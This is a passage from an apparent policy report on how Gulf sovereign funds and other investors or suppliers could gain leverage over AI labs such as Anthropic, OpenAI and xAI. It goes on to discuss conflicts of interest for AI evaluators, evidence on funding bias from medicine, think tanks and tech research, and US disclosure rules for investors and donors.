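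A fund that bought $1 billion of shares at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would own about 0.1% of the company, assuming that the valuation covers all shares and that each share is worth the same. Anthropic sold many new shares in November, which would make the fraction a little smaller.

The fund's share of the votes would be smaller still. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N, so Class A is at most 72% of the stock. A holding of 0.104% of the company would be about 0.144% of Class A, and 49.9% of that is roughly 0.07% of general votes. The true figure would be slightly higher because other companies also hold Class N.

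A much larger investor, with 5% of Class A, would have about 2.5% of general votes (5% of 49.9%), assuming that every share votes and that the founders' company keeps its 50.1%. At the May valuation, such a stake could cost up to $35 billion.

Even that investor could not elect a director. If every Class A shareholder voted the same way, the founders' single share would still outvote them on all three seats filled by general vote, and the other four seats do not depend on such votes. The investor would therefore have almost no control over the company, except on matters where the law gives Class A a separate vote, in which it would have its full 5%, and through any special rights it had obtained by contract.

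None of this limits leverage, as Anthropic's suppliers show. Amazon and Google own 28% of the company and have no general voting rights, yet Anthropic depends on both for computing. Nolan (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. Rijo found that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract.

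Another supplier, the chip company Broadcom, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for computing equipment. The interest rate on new debt rises from 9% to 13% during what the contract calls a Breach Period. These terms let suppliers reward or punish Anthropic in ways that their shares do not. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, the clearest documents about leverage over Anthropic concern American companies, and no comparable contract with a Gulf state is public.

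### The need for another funding round

A fund that is unhappy with a developer can sell its shares to someone else, but it cannot make the developer repay the money it invested. Its leverage therefore comes mainly from the money it might provide next, and is greatest when the developer is short of cash and has few other investors to turn to.

The best-known example involves Mubadala and the American conglomerate General Electric (GE). In 2009 Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6% of GE and intended to become one of its ten largest shareholders. In 2010 the two companies set up a finance business in Abu Dhabi, each committing the same amount of capital. A press account called the business a cornerstone of the emirate's plan to develop its financial sector and train its citizens. The rating agency Moody's later described the business's profitability as modest.

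Bortolotti and colleagues believe that GE agreed to the venture in return for Mubadala's capital, and so put Abu Dhabi's development goals ahead of the interests of its other shareholders. The order of events and the venture's official purpose support this view. However, they cite no contract or statement from GE that links the two deals, and the venture's modest profits may simply mean that it was a poor investment. The case is plausible evidence, but not proof, that a state with a tiny stake can change what a large company does. It also concerns an investment decision rather than a safety judgement.

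Anthropic is in a stronger position than most companies that seek capital. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in late October 2026. When the listing closed, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from seven technology companies that bought Class N shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, according to Zinner. With its earlier cash, that gives it nearly $250 billion, and it has committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

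A fund that offers another $1 billion therefore has little leverage if it threatens to withdraw, since that is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November. The company needed capital more urgently in 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended taking Gulf money partly by arguing that competitors would have it. That need may become urgent again. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so the company is relying on enormous revenue growth or on investors it has yet to find.

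### Gulf data centres and government customers

Stargate UAE, OpenAI's data-centre project with G42 in Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of one gigawatt and is part of a five-gigawatt campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the campus's first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by 8 December 2026.

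A data centre gives the host government leverage because nobody can move it. The state can delay power, permits or the next phase of construction, and a developer that has planned its services around the site would need months or years to replace it. A company can copy its software to another country fairly quickly, but it still needs chips and electricity there to run it.

In September 2026 the UAE showed that a host state can reshape infrastructure its partners expect to use. After the Iran war it began quietly revising the plan for the campus, according to six people cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran had named the site as a target, and the UAE decided to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). The UAE changed the plan for its own security,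 and there is no sign that it meant to put pressure on OpenAI. The episode also does not show that OpenAI behaved differently as a result.

The Emirati side would also lose if OpenAI left, because G42 would have to find another customer for a large cluster. G42 also relies on the US government to keep allowing exports of advanced chips. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, says that Gulf data-centre projects generally depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI. Closing the site would hurt both parties, which makes a threat to do so less believable.

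A shared interest may matter more than any threat. OpenAI and the Emirati government both benefit if the US government continues to license chip exports to the UAE. OpenAI could lobby for those exports without anyone in Abu Dhabi asking it to, and an outsider could not tell whether it was serving its investor or its own business.

Access to the Gulf market is another source of leverage. Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). They include work with the government on permits and with Mubadala on investments. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a new OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Mubadala is thus both a customer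 of OpenAI and a founding partner of MGX, an OpenAI shareholder, while OpenAI may be raising money from the region.

Abu Dhabi may have offered OpenAI contracts and capital together, expecting it to be accommodating in return, or OpenAI may have made an ordinary sale to a rich government that wants to use AI widely and also invests in it. The timing of the deals fits both explanations. No public evidence shows that OpenAI softened a safety rule, withheld research or changed its models' answers for Abu Dhabi, but the suspicion that it did is reasonable enough to justify asking what the contracts require.

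xAI's position in Saudi Arabia is similar, though HUMAIN itself linked its investment in xAI to the two companies' earlier agreement to build data centres and deploy Grok in the kingdom. HUMAIN intends to build more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper, and the data centres planned with xAI are a modest part of that.

HUMAIN's statement is good evidence that the business deal and the investment are connected, but not that either one bought influence over the model. A chatbot deployed across a country will be asked about that country's rulers, so the Saudi government has an obvious reason to care how Grok answers. There is no public evidence that xAI has changed Grok's answers to please the government. Researchers could partly test this by asking Grok the same questions about Saudi politics inside and outside the kingdom.

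Fear of offending a funder can influence a developer even if the funder makes no threat or request. An executive may cut a paragraph criticising an investor's government, or decide not to start a project that would embarrass it. Gilson and Milhaupt give an American example of how readily companies cooperate with governments. When the US National Security Agency asked telephone companies for their customers' call records, only one company refused, although the request had a questionable legal basis.

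The agency owned no shares in those companies, so this sort of influence doesn't require ownership. But the US government regulates American phone companies and has far more power over them than a Gulf state has over an American lab. The example therefore supports the general mechanism but is weak evidence of how much influence a Gulf state would have. The evidence about AI developers is weakest for this kind of influence, partly because outsiders have nothing to find when someone cuts a paragraph in advance.

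### How companies fare with sovereign funds as shareholders

Financial research offers a broader test than individual cases, though it measures companies' value and not their independence. Bortolotti and colleagues compared 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors in the same countries and period. The sovereign funds' purchases were worth $352 billion in total.

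Their main measure was the abnormal return, which is the change in a company's share price around an announcement beyond what the wider market would explain. Prices usually rise when a large investor buys in. The abnormal return averaged 0.84% for sovereign funds and 4.82% for private investors. Much of the gap arose because sovereign funds choose larger and more profitable companies. After controlling for differences between the companies and the deals, the researchers still found a gap of 1.31 percentage points, which they call the sovereign wealth fund discount. This discount was worth more than $60 million for the average investment.

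The researchers considered three explanations for how sovereign funds might affect a company:

- The funds might be better supervisors than private investors, because they are large and patient. This predicts a premium, which the data did not show.
- They might pursue their governments' political aims at other shareholders' expense.
- They might be so anxious to avoid controversy that they fail to hold managers to account.

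The discount's pattern best fits political interference. It was larger when funds under strict government control bought bigger stakes, and when a fund took a board seat. It was smaller for funds more independent of their governments, above all Norway's. In the three years after a sovereign fund invested, companies' return on assets and sales growth also fell relative to those of companies with private investors.

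On the study's index of political control, QIA scored 3, the maximum, Mubadala scored 2.5 and Norway's fund scored 0. Fotak said governments should treat the funds individually, since the study found no negative effects from Norway's investments (University at Buffalo, 2015). *Taming Leviathan*, a later paper by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, found a larger discount for funds from non-democratic countries, but also for investments in a fund's own country. The Gulf funds come from non-democratic countries, which is linked to a larger discount, but their stakes in American labs are foreign investments, which are linked to a smaller one.

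The study is limited evidence about AI labs. A share price reflects what traders expect, and traders may have been wrong about the funds. Controls can't remove every difference between companies that attract state money and those that don't. The average stakes in the study, about 11% for QIA and 34% for Mubadala, were also far larger than those in the labs. Since the discount increased with the size of politically controlled stakes, the results give little reason to expect much harm from a holding of 0.1%. But they do support the view that a fund's relationship with its government matters, and that investors were right to distinguish Abu Dhabi's funds from Norway's.

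The study does not cover whether a company would publish bad news about safety. A lab could become more profitable by keeping quiet about a dangerous model, and that would count as an improvement on the study's measures.

### Suspending the votes on state-owned shares

Gilson and Milhaupt proposed in 2008 that shares in an American company should lose their votes while a foreign state's fund owns them, and regain them when sold to an owner that no government controls. At the time, sovereign funds were rescuing Western banks and had put $60 billion into them in six months. The proposal appeared in the *Stanford Law Review* that March, according to Columbia Law School's *Controlling Interests*.

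The professors started from a conflict between shareholders. Most investors gain from a company only through its shares, so they want the shares to be worth more. A state can gain in other ways, for example if the company gives technology to a business in its country. The state receives all of that benefit but bears only a small part of the company's loss. They argued that more disclosure would not solve the problem, because a minister could later ask a fund that now invests purely for profit to serve other aims.

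If a fund's votes were suspended, governments would not have to judge its motives or question one another about why they invest. A fund that wants only a financial return loses little, because the votes are restored when it sells its shares and the buyer should therefore pay full price. But a fund that wants influence gets less for its money, so it has a reason to stay away.

Anthropic has used a similar mechanism for strategic partners such as Google, whose interests as suppliers may conflict with those of other shareholders. Their Class N shares have no general votes, but generally convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. A Gulf fund that holds Class A shares keeps its votes.

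One objection is that the proposal takes away influence that sovereign funds hardly use. Apart from Norway's, they are almost entirely disengaged from the governance of American companies, according to Rose's *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance*. Supporters could answer that a passive fund may become active during a political dispute, so it makes sense to remove its influence beforehand. Even so, the immediate benefit would be small, because most of the funds are passive now.

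The funds could object that votes are valuable while they hold the shares, not just when they sell. *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance* (2013) quotes the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code for sovereign funds, which treat ownership rights as a fundamental part of an investment's value. A fund that plans to hold shares for decades might want to vote against a reckless merger, and the prospect of a good resale price would not replace that protection. Taking votes away from large shareholders could also benefit poor managers. Gilson and Milhaupt themselves suggested that banks may have welcomed sovereign funds in 2008 partly because the funds seemed unlikely to demand changes.

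Other countries might retaliate. The professors expected them to suspend the votes of American public funds, such as the Californian pension fund CalPERS, which has used its votes to press for better governance abroad. They thought this would do little harm. It may do more now, because the US government has begun to act as a strategic shareholder, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance* describes.

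For AI developers, the most serious weakness of removing a fund's votes is that the fund would still have leverage. Gilson and Milhaupt argued that a fund's informal influence depends largely on its votes, since managers who refuse a request know that the fund could help to remove them. They accepted that a company hoping for more capital might still try to please a fund without votes, and that a state could demand favours through its own companies in return for a contract or entry to its market. They expected disclosure rules for listed companies to expose the largest bargains of this kind.

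At a founder-controlled lab, the link between votes and influence is already weak. Removing the 2.5% of general votes in the earlier example would not change the outcome of any board election at Anthropic, and a Gulf state could still offer another round of investment, a government contract or a gigawatt of computing capacity.

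## What a conflict of interest is, and whether funding changes judgement

A lab that hopes for another investment from a Gulf fund has a reason not to offend the fund's government. Outsiders can rarely establish whether that reason affected a particular decision. Rules on conflicts of interest avoid this problem because they are based on the circumstances of a judgement rather than the person's motives.

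Medicine still uses the definition of a conflict of interest from Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the duty that comes with the role, which for an AI evaluator is to find out accurately whether a model is dangerous. A secondary interest is anything else the person might gain, such as money, promotion or a favour for a friend.

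Most secondary interests are legitimate, according to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which builds on Thompson's work. They become a problem only when they carry more weight in a decision than the primary interest. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts people more.

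The National Academies also reworded the definition to refer to circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, repeats this wording and adds that a conflict does not indicate wrongdoing. An evaluator that says it has never changed a finding for a funder may be telling the truth, but it still has the conflict. Most people who rely on its reports cannot check them, and those who can may do so only after the harm has happened.

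### Individual, institutional and apparent conflicts

An individual conflict of interest belongs to one person. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, notes that many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. An expert who audits a company they hold shares in could gain from a favourable result, even if the auditing organisation took no money from that company. The organisation can solve this by giving the work to someone else.

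An institutional conflict of interest affects the whole organisation. If a foreign state supplies half of an evaluator's budget, every employee has an interest in keeping that state satisfied, including people who never meet a donor, so taking one person off a project does not help. At GovAI, an AI policy research group, people with moderate or strong conflicts withdraw from the decision concerned. To address institutional conflicts, the group refuses donations that it believes might compromise its independence.

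The distinction between actual and apparent conflicts causes more confusion. Some policies imply that a conflict is "actual" only if the person favoured the secondary interest, which makes every other conflict sound harmless. The National Academies reject this usage. If a payment has distorted someone's judgement, they have committed a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct or taking a kickback.

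The term "apparent conflict" is more useful when it refers to a conflict that disappears once people know the facts. For example, a newspaper might report that an evaluator took "Emirati money" when the donor is a retired British engineer who lives in Dubai and has no ties to the state or to any lab. Naming the donor would show that there was no conflict. If the donor were instead a state fund with shares in the lab being evaluated, naming it would confirm the conflict.

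Rules that treat every suspicion as a conflict also have drawbacks. Harvard's Ash Center reports an example from Thompson and a colleague, Fung, in which conflict rules kept an educational economist from working on federal student-loan policy because she had a student loan, as tens of millions of Americans do.

### Bias, dependence, corruption and complicity

Bias is a distortion of judgement, and it can exist even when no money is involved. A researcher on a secure university salary who has believed for twenty years that AI will destroy humanity may read every test result as confirmation. An evaluator with a serious conflict of interest may still report its results accurately.

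An organisation is financially dependent on a funder if it could not easily replace that funder. This creates a conflict of interest only if the funder cares what the organisation concludes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates the freedom to judge and publish from the ability to keep running tests. An evaluator may have either without the other. For example, it may be free to publish while its supply of computing power is insecure.

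The researchers examined twelve African evaluation projects. Groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access the tests relied on were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the framework, which counts the ability to sustain the work as part of independence. The result is better evidence of how common limited independence is than of how funders affect findings.

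Corruption involves a bargain or an abuse of position, as when an evaluator deletes a finding in return for payment. A conflict of interest may tempt people into such a bargain, but it exists before anyone proposes one.

Complicity concerns the funder's conduct, not the recipient's judgement. A group funded by a government that jails its critics may help that government look respectable, even if everything the group publishes is accurate. A sponsorship manager at a nuclear-weapons contractor told Egeland and Pelopidas that the company funded think tanks largely to improve its brand (*No such thing as a free donation?*, 2022). A promise of editorial freedom would protect a think tank's judgement, but it could make the complicity worse, because a sponsor gains more prestige from a think tank that people regard as independent.

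### Four invented cases

The National Academies suggest judging the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely when the money is large compared with the recipient's budget, the relationship is long and the recipient has wide discretion. The potential harm is greater when many people rely on the judgement and nobody independent reviews it.

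**An evaluator paid by a state that owns part of the lab.** Suppose a state fund owns 2% of a lab worth $900 billion and pays an evaluator $5 million to test the lab's new model. If an alarming report cut the lab's value by 1%, the fund's $18 billion stake would lose $180 million, or 36 times the evaluator's fee. The primary interest is an accurate report, and the evaluator's secondary interest is in pleasing the fund that pays it.

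*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the outcome. Both terms would help to protect this report, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. To remove the conflict, someone with no stake in the lab would have to choose and pay the evaluator. The problem is not limited to foreign states. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside tests typically happen when the developer agrees to or pays for them. A developer has even more to lose from a bad result than a shareholder with 2%.

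Suppose a lab has criticised a government that invests in it, and then discovers that the government's police have used the lab's model to track dissidents. If the lab has promised to report misuse, its primary duty is to publish what it found. Its secondary interest is in the government's next investment or data-centre contract. Past criticism is good evidence that the lab can resist pressure, but the conflict remains, because the lab may lose far more by this disclosure than it did by earlier ones. It may also have criticised the government only on matters the government cares little about.

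Selling the government's shares would end the conflict only if the lab had no other business with the government and no prospect of any. The lab could instead let an outside body that gains nothing from the government decide whether to publish.

A commercial lab might reply that it also has a duty to its shareholders to raise capital. The National Academies call a clash between two genuine duties a conflict of obligation, and neither duty automatically takes priority. That description may fit a decision about where to build a data centre, but it doesn't fit a misuse report, because a lab that presents a report as complete and accurate has already told readers that its duty to them comes first.

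Suppose a campaign group called for a halt to advanced AI before it met a foreign donor who shares that view. Its primary duty is to describe the evidence honestly, and its secondary interest is in renewing the gift. For now, honesty serves both, so the money affects how many people the group reaches more than what it tells them. The conflict would become serious if new evidence persuaded the staff that a halt was a mistake, because they could lose their jobs for admitting it.

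The donor could remove most of this conflict by committing to several years of payments regardless of the positions the group takes. It would also help if the group had enough other donors to survive losing this one. Neither step would satisfy a legislator who objects to foreign money amplifying one side of a domestic debate. That objection is about who pays for political speech, and it would apply even if the group's judgement were perfect.

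**A large unrestricted gift with no further gift expected.** Suppose a foreign engineer dies and leaves an evaluator $50 million to spend as it likes. The primary interest is again accurate testing, and there is almost no secondary interest to conflict with it, because nobody can withdraw the money or refuse to renew it. Adan and colleagues similarly treat philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, but computing credits from a provider as only partly under its control. The National Academies also consider a one-time grant less likely to influence the recipient than long-term funding.

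A much smaller gift repeated every year could therefore create a more serious conflict than this bequest. Research cited by the National Academies suggests that even small gifts can influence people without their noticing, partly because the gifts keep a relationship going.

The bequest could still lead to a conflict later. If the evaluator spends the $50 million on hiring, it will need another large donor when the money runs out, and it may start to avoid findings that likely donors would dislike. Spending only the investment income would prevent this.

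### Evidence from medicine

Researchers have studied the effect of funding most thoroughly in medicine, where trial reports usually list the funders and many trials address similar questions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and others, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with those that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

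Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

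The review is least informative about harms, which are the closest parallel to AI safety testing. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported them. The estimate was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make a product look safer, make it look less safe, or have no effect.

The usual quality checks did not explain why sponsored studies were more favourable. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias must therefore have another source. A company might, for example, test its drug against a weak competitor or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers), which suggests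 that some of the bias comes from how researchers describe their data.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The study did not compare these with fully independent trials, and highly cited trials probably include more successes than trials in general.

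Medical sponsors also often help run the trials they fund. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined the protocols of 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or its contractor in only one trial. A foreign donor who funds an evaluator but never sees the test results has much less opportunity to affect them.

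### Evidence from think tanks

Think tanks, many of which take money from foreign states, are a closer match for organisations that write about AI policy. To study research on nuclear weapons, Egeland and Pelopidas searched the donor lists of 45 leading foreign-policy and defence think tanks, and interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who managed grants for funders.

Of the 45 think tanks, 58% listed money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons, and 91% listed money from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Since 56% listed both, about 42 of the 45 listed at least one. The abstract's claim that "effectively all" took such money is therefore safer than the article's statement that every one did. The researchers also defined an interested government broadly, counting 39 states, including all of NATO.

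One of the nine analysts interviewed had resigned after a director cancelled a research project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that closed when its largest donor, the government of a country protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, withdrew its money after critical work on deterrence. Such direct censorship seemed to be rare, though all but one or two of the nine admitted to censoring themselves.

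A former grant manager for a foreign ministry described the same pressure from the funder's side, saying the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". An analyst whose think tank had close ties to its main funder was somewhat reassured that the funder could not easily withdraw the money. Both accounts support the idea that a funder's leverage comes mainly from its control over future payments.

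Thirteen interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. The researchers found some interviewees through recommendations and did not try to make the sample representative. Unhappy former employees may have been more willing to talk. Because nearly every think tank took money from interested funders, the study had no group without such funding for comparison.

The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) found that foreign governments and the companies they own gave at least $110 million to 50 influential American think tanks over five years. The United Arab Emirates gave the most, $16.7 million, and Qatar gave $9.1 million. The true total is probably higher, because 18 of the 50 disclosed almost nothing about their donors. Quincy is one of the 50 think tanks and campaigns against what it considers an overly militarised foreign policy.

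It also collected cases in which a donor may have affected a text:

- The Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for a private report on whether the Emirates should join an agreement that restricts missile and drone exports. The Emirati ambassador said it would help push the debate "in the right direction".
- The Center for American Progress, which had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the Emirates, dropped a call for consequences from a statement on the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.
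- The Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft about Iran. The report's author accepted some small changes and kept the main argument.

In the first case the money clearly funded the report, though the centre might have reached the same conclusions without it. The Khashoggi statement is more troubling, but staff may have disagreed about policy. The Atlantic Council's author seems to have resisted a funder on the point that mattered most. Quincy says its funding data do not imply causation.

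The Washington Times (2020) reported an earlier count that put foreign funding of the top 50 American think tanks at almost $175 million for 2014 to 2018. The study's author said that donors had often bought silence. If so, researchers who study only published reports will miss much of the effect of funding.

### Evidence from AI and technology research

Recent research on AI funding mostly counts ties to companies and does not test whether those ties change conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology and treated every industry affiliation as a conflict of interest. Nearly 28% of the papers had at least one author with such an affiliation, and in 2024 more than a third did. This test is broad, since a company's employee may write about grammar with nothing at stake for the employer.

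*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded papers attract more citations and draw on a narrower range of work. Industry money may therefore affect which ideas get attention, but citation counts cannot show whether a paper's findings suited its funder. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of a prominent AI policy article's seventeen authors had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies that future AI rules might affect. These affiliations are a conflict of interest, but they do not show that the article would have argued anything different without them.

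*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of 295 papers on social media in leading journals had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Papers with such ties were unusually common in work on users who share misinformation, and unusually rare in work on how the platforms operate. The companies would presumably prefer that emphasis. However, the study measured broad topics, not whether individual findings favoured the companies.

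Choices of method can also favour a company without anyone falsifying data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of Facebook's effects. One looked for benefits to well-being and counted results as significant at a p-value below 0.1, a lenient threshold. A later collaboration with Meta looked for political effects and used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of comparisons. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers judged the effect not significant. It would have been significant under the lenient threshold. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, so the stricter study was probably the better one, but a company can gain when researchers test for harms more strictly than for benefits.

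### Do funders change minds or choose allies?

Almost all of this evidence is open to the objection that funders choose people who already agree with them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call this "industrial selection". By supporting honest researchers whose views suit it, a company can shift the research as a whole without interfering in their work or changing anyone's mind.

Selective funding can create a large gap between funded and unfunded researchers without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers believe a product is safe and 50 believe it is harmful, and a company funds 20 of those who believe it is safe. All of the funded researchers favour the product, compared with 30 of the 80 unfunded ones, or 37.5%. That gap is much wider than the one Cochrane found. If funded researchers publish two papers each and the others publish one, 70 of the 120 papers, or 58%,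 will favour the product, even though the field is evenly divided.

Older reporting on foreign government funding has the same ambiguity. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Truthdig's *Are Think Tanks Selling Influence to Foreign Powers?*, found that more than a dozen Washington think tanks took money from foreign governments while promoting policies that often matched the donors' priorities. The governments may have changed the think tanks' positions or chosen ones that already agreed with them.

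Selection cannot explain everything, because the cancelled project and the grant manager's account of withholding future money both involve pressure on people who might otherwise have said something else. But Egeland and Pelopidas themselves concluded that funders' main influence is in deciding who gets paid to speak at all.

If a donor selected a group without changing its views, it is unfair to call the group compromised, because its judgement is still its own. But a legislator who hears mainly from well-funded groups still gets a skewed picture. Correcting that would take a wider mix of funders, since guarantees of editorial freedom don't help when the groups are already free.

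A study would need to measure people's views before they received any money in order to distinguish selection from influence. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. That would be an improvement, but some people may join because their views have already changed, so the study would also need a comparison group of similar people who received no money. This group could be applicants whom a funder narrowly rejected, though a lottery among qualified applicants would be better. The study would have to follow abandoned projects as well as published ones, and the people who score the conclusions should not know who funded the work.

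An experiment could isolate the influence of funding more directly. Researchers could give evaluators identical test results from an AI model, tell a random half that a state with shares in the lab was paying, and compare the reports. To detect a difference between 60% and 76% by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 130 evaluators in each group. Recruiting that many would be hard in such a young field. The experiment would also miss the effect of hoping for future contracts, unless the researchers could make that prospect believable.

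### How far these findings apply to AI

The medical evidence applies best to a lab that pays for tests of its own model, because in both cases the payer sells the product and a bad result threatens its sales. The risk may be greater in AI because methods for testing it are still developing, and the National Academies observe that standard methods leave less room for improper influence. But it would be wrong to use the figure of 1.27 as an estimate for AI evaluations.

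Medical sponsorship is a poor comparison for a Gulf fund with a tiny stake in an AI lab. The fund doesn't build the AI model or run the tests, and it would have to influence the lab's management to affect a safety report. None of these medical or think-tank studies examined whether a company's safety statements change after a foreign state buys a small stake in it.

Think tanks are the better comparison for nonprofits with foreign donors, because both depend on renewed grants and make judgements that outsiders cannot easily score as right or wrong. The evidence makes it plausible that such groups avoid subjects their funders dislike, but it gives no usable estimate of how often. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts of interest among AI evaluators as still needing research.

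The direction of any bias may also differ. Drug companies want studies to show that their products work, while a donor who fears AI may prefer alarming results. If funding tilts judgement towards the result the funder prefers, a safety group with such a donor could exaggerate a danger as easily as an evaluator paid by a lab could play one down.

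## What must be disclosed, and what disclosure achieves

Readers can allow for a funder's interests only if they know who the funder is. In the United States, disclosure depends mainly on the recipient's legal form. If a foreign state buys $5 million of shares in a private company, nobody has to tell the public. A university that receives the same sum must report it to the federal government. A charity must name the donor to the tax authority, but not usually to anyone else.

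| Who reports | What must go in the report | Where it goes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company selling shares | Sum raised, executives and directors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | All of it, but it includes no investors' names |
| Company about to list | Holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares | SEC, in the prospectus | Names and holdings |
| Shareholder in a listed company | Its own holding, once above 5% of a class of voting shares | SEC | Name and holding |
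| Manager of at least $100m in US-listed shares | Its holding in each company, every quarter | SEC | Manager's name and holdings |
| Large AI developer in New York, from January 2027 | Owners of 5% or more if private, 50% or more if listed | A state office | At least the names of the developers that filed |
| US charity | Donors of $5,000 or more, with a higher threshold for some charities | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Sums, usually without names |
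| US university | Gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from one foreign source | Department of Education | Sums by country, usually without private donors' names |
| Agent of a foreign principal in the US | The relationship, payments and activities, whatever the sum | Justice Department | Nearly all of it |
| Person in Britain whom a foreign state directs to influence politics | The arrangement, whatever the sum | Home Office | An entry in a public register |

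### Private companies

A private American company has no general duty to name its shareholders. When it raises money, it usually files a short notice with the SEC, the US markets regulator, but the notice does not identify the investors. A private company in Britain must list its shareholders in a public filing, though a listed shareholder may be a holding company.

In 2021 Congress required many companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control or profit from them, to the Treasury. The requirement would have revealed little about the large labs, because the register was confidential, exempted large companies and set its ownership threshold at 25%. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

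Outsiders rely on what companies choose to announce. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it named ten investors that led or co-led the round, then listed "significant investors" that included MGX and Temasek. It did not define "significant" or say how much any of these investors put in.

The Qatar Investment Authority was not on the list, but QIA (2026) announced the same day that it had taken part, for the third funding round in a row, also without giving a sum. QIA was not hiding its investment, so Anthropic may have left it out simply because it was small for the round. But someone who read only Anthropic's announcement would not have learned that Qatar's state fund had increased its stake.

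Comparing announcements over time roughly shows which investors are becoming more important. Anthropic (2025) listed GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, among the significant investors in a $13 billion round in September 2025, and by May 2026 it was a co-leader. GIC's commitment had probably grown, but the announcements don't show whether it owned 0.2% of the company or 2%.

Even the largest shareholders' stakes were hard to establish. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding* (2026) reports that before the listing, Amazon's percentage stake in Anthropic was undisclosed and Google's was known from court documents.

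### Listed companies

When a company lists on a stock market, its prospectus must name its largest owners. After that, anyone who passes 5% of a class of voting shares must file a public report. Shareholders who may try to influence the company must describe their plans and the source of their money. Passive shareholders can file a shorter form.

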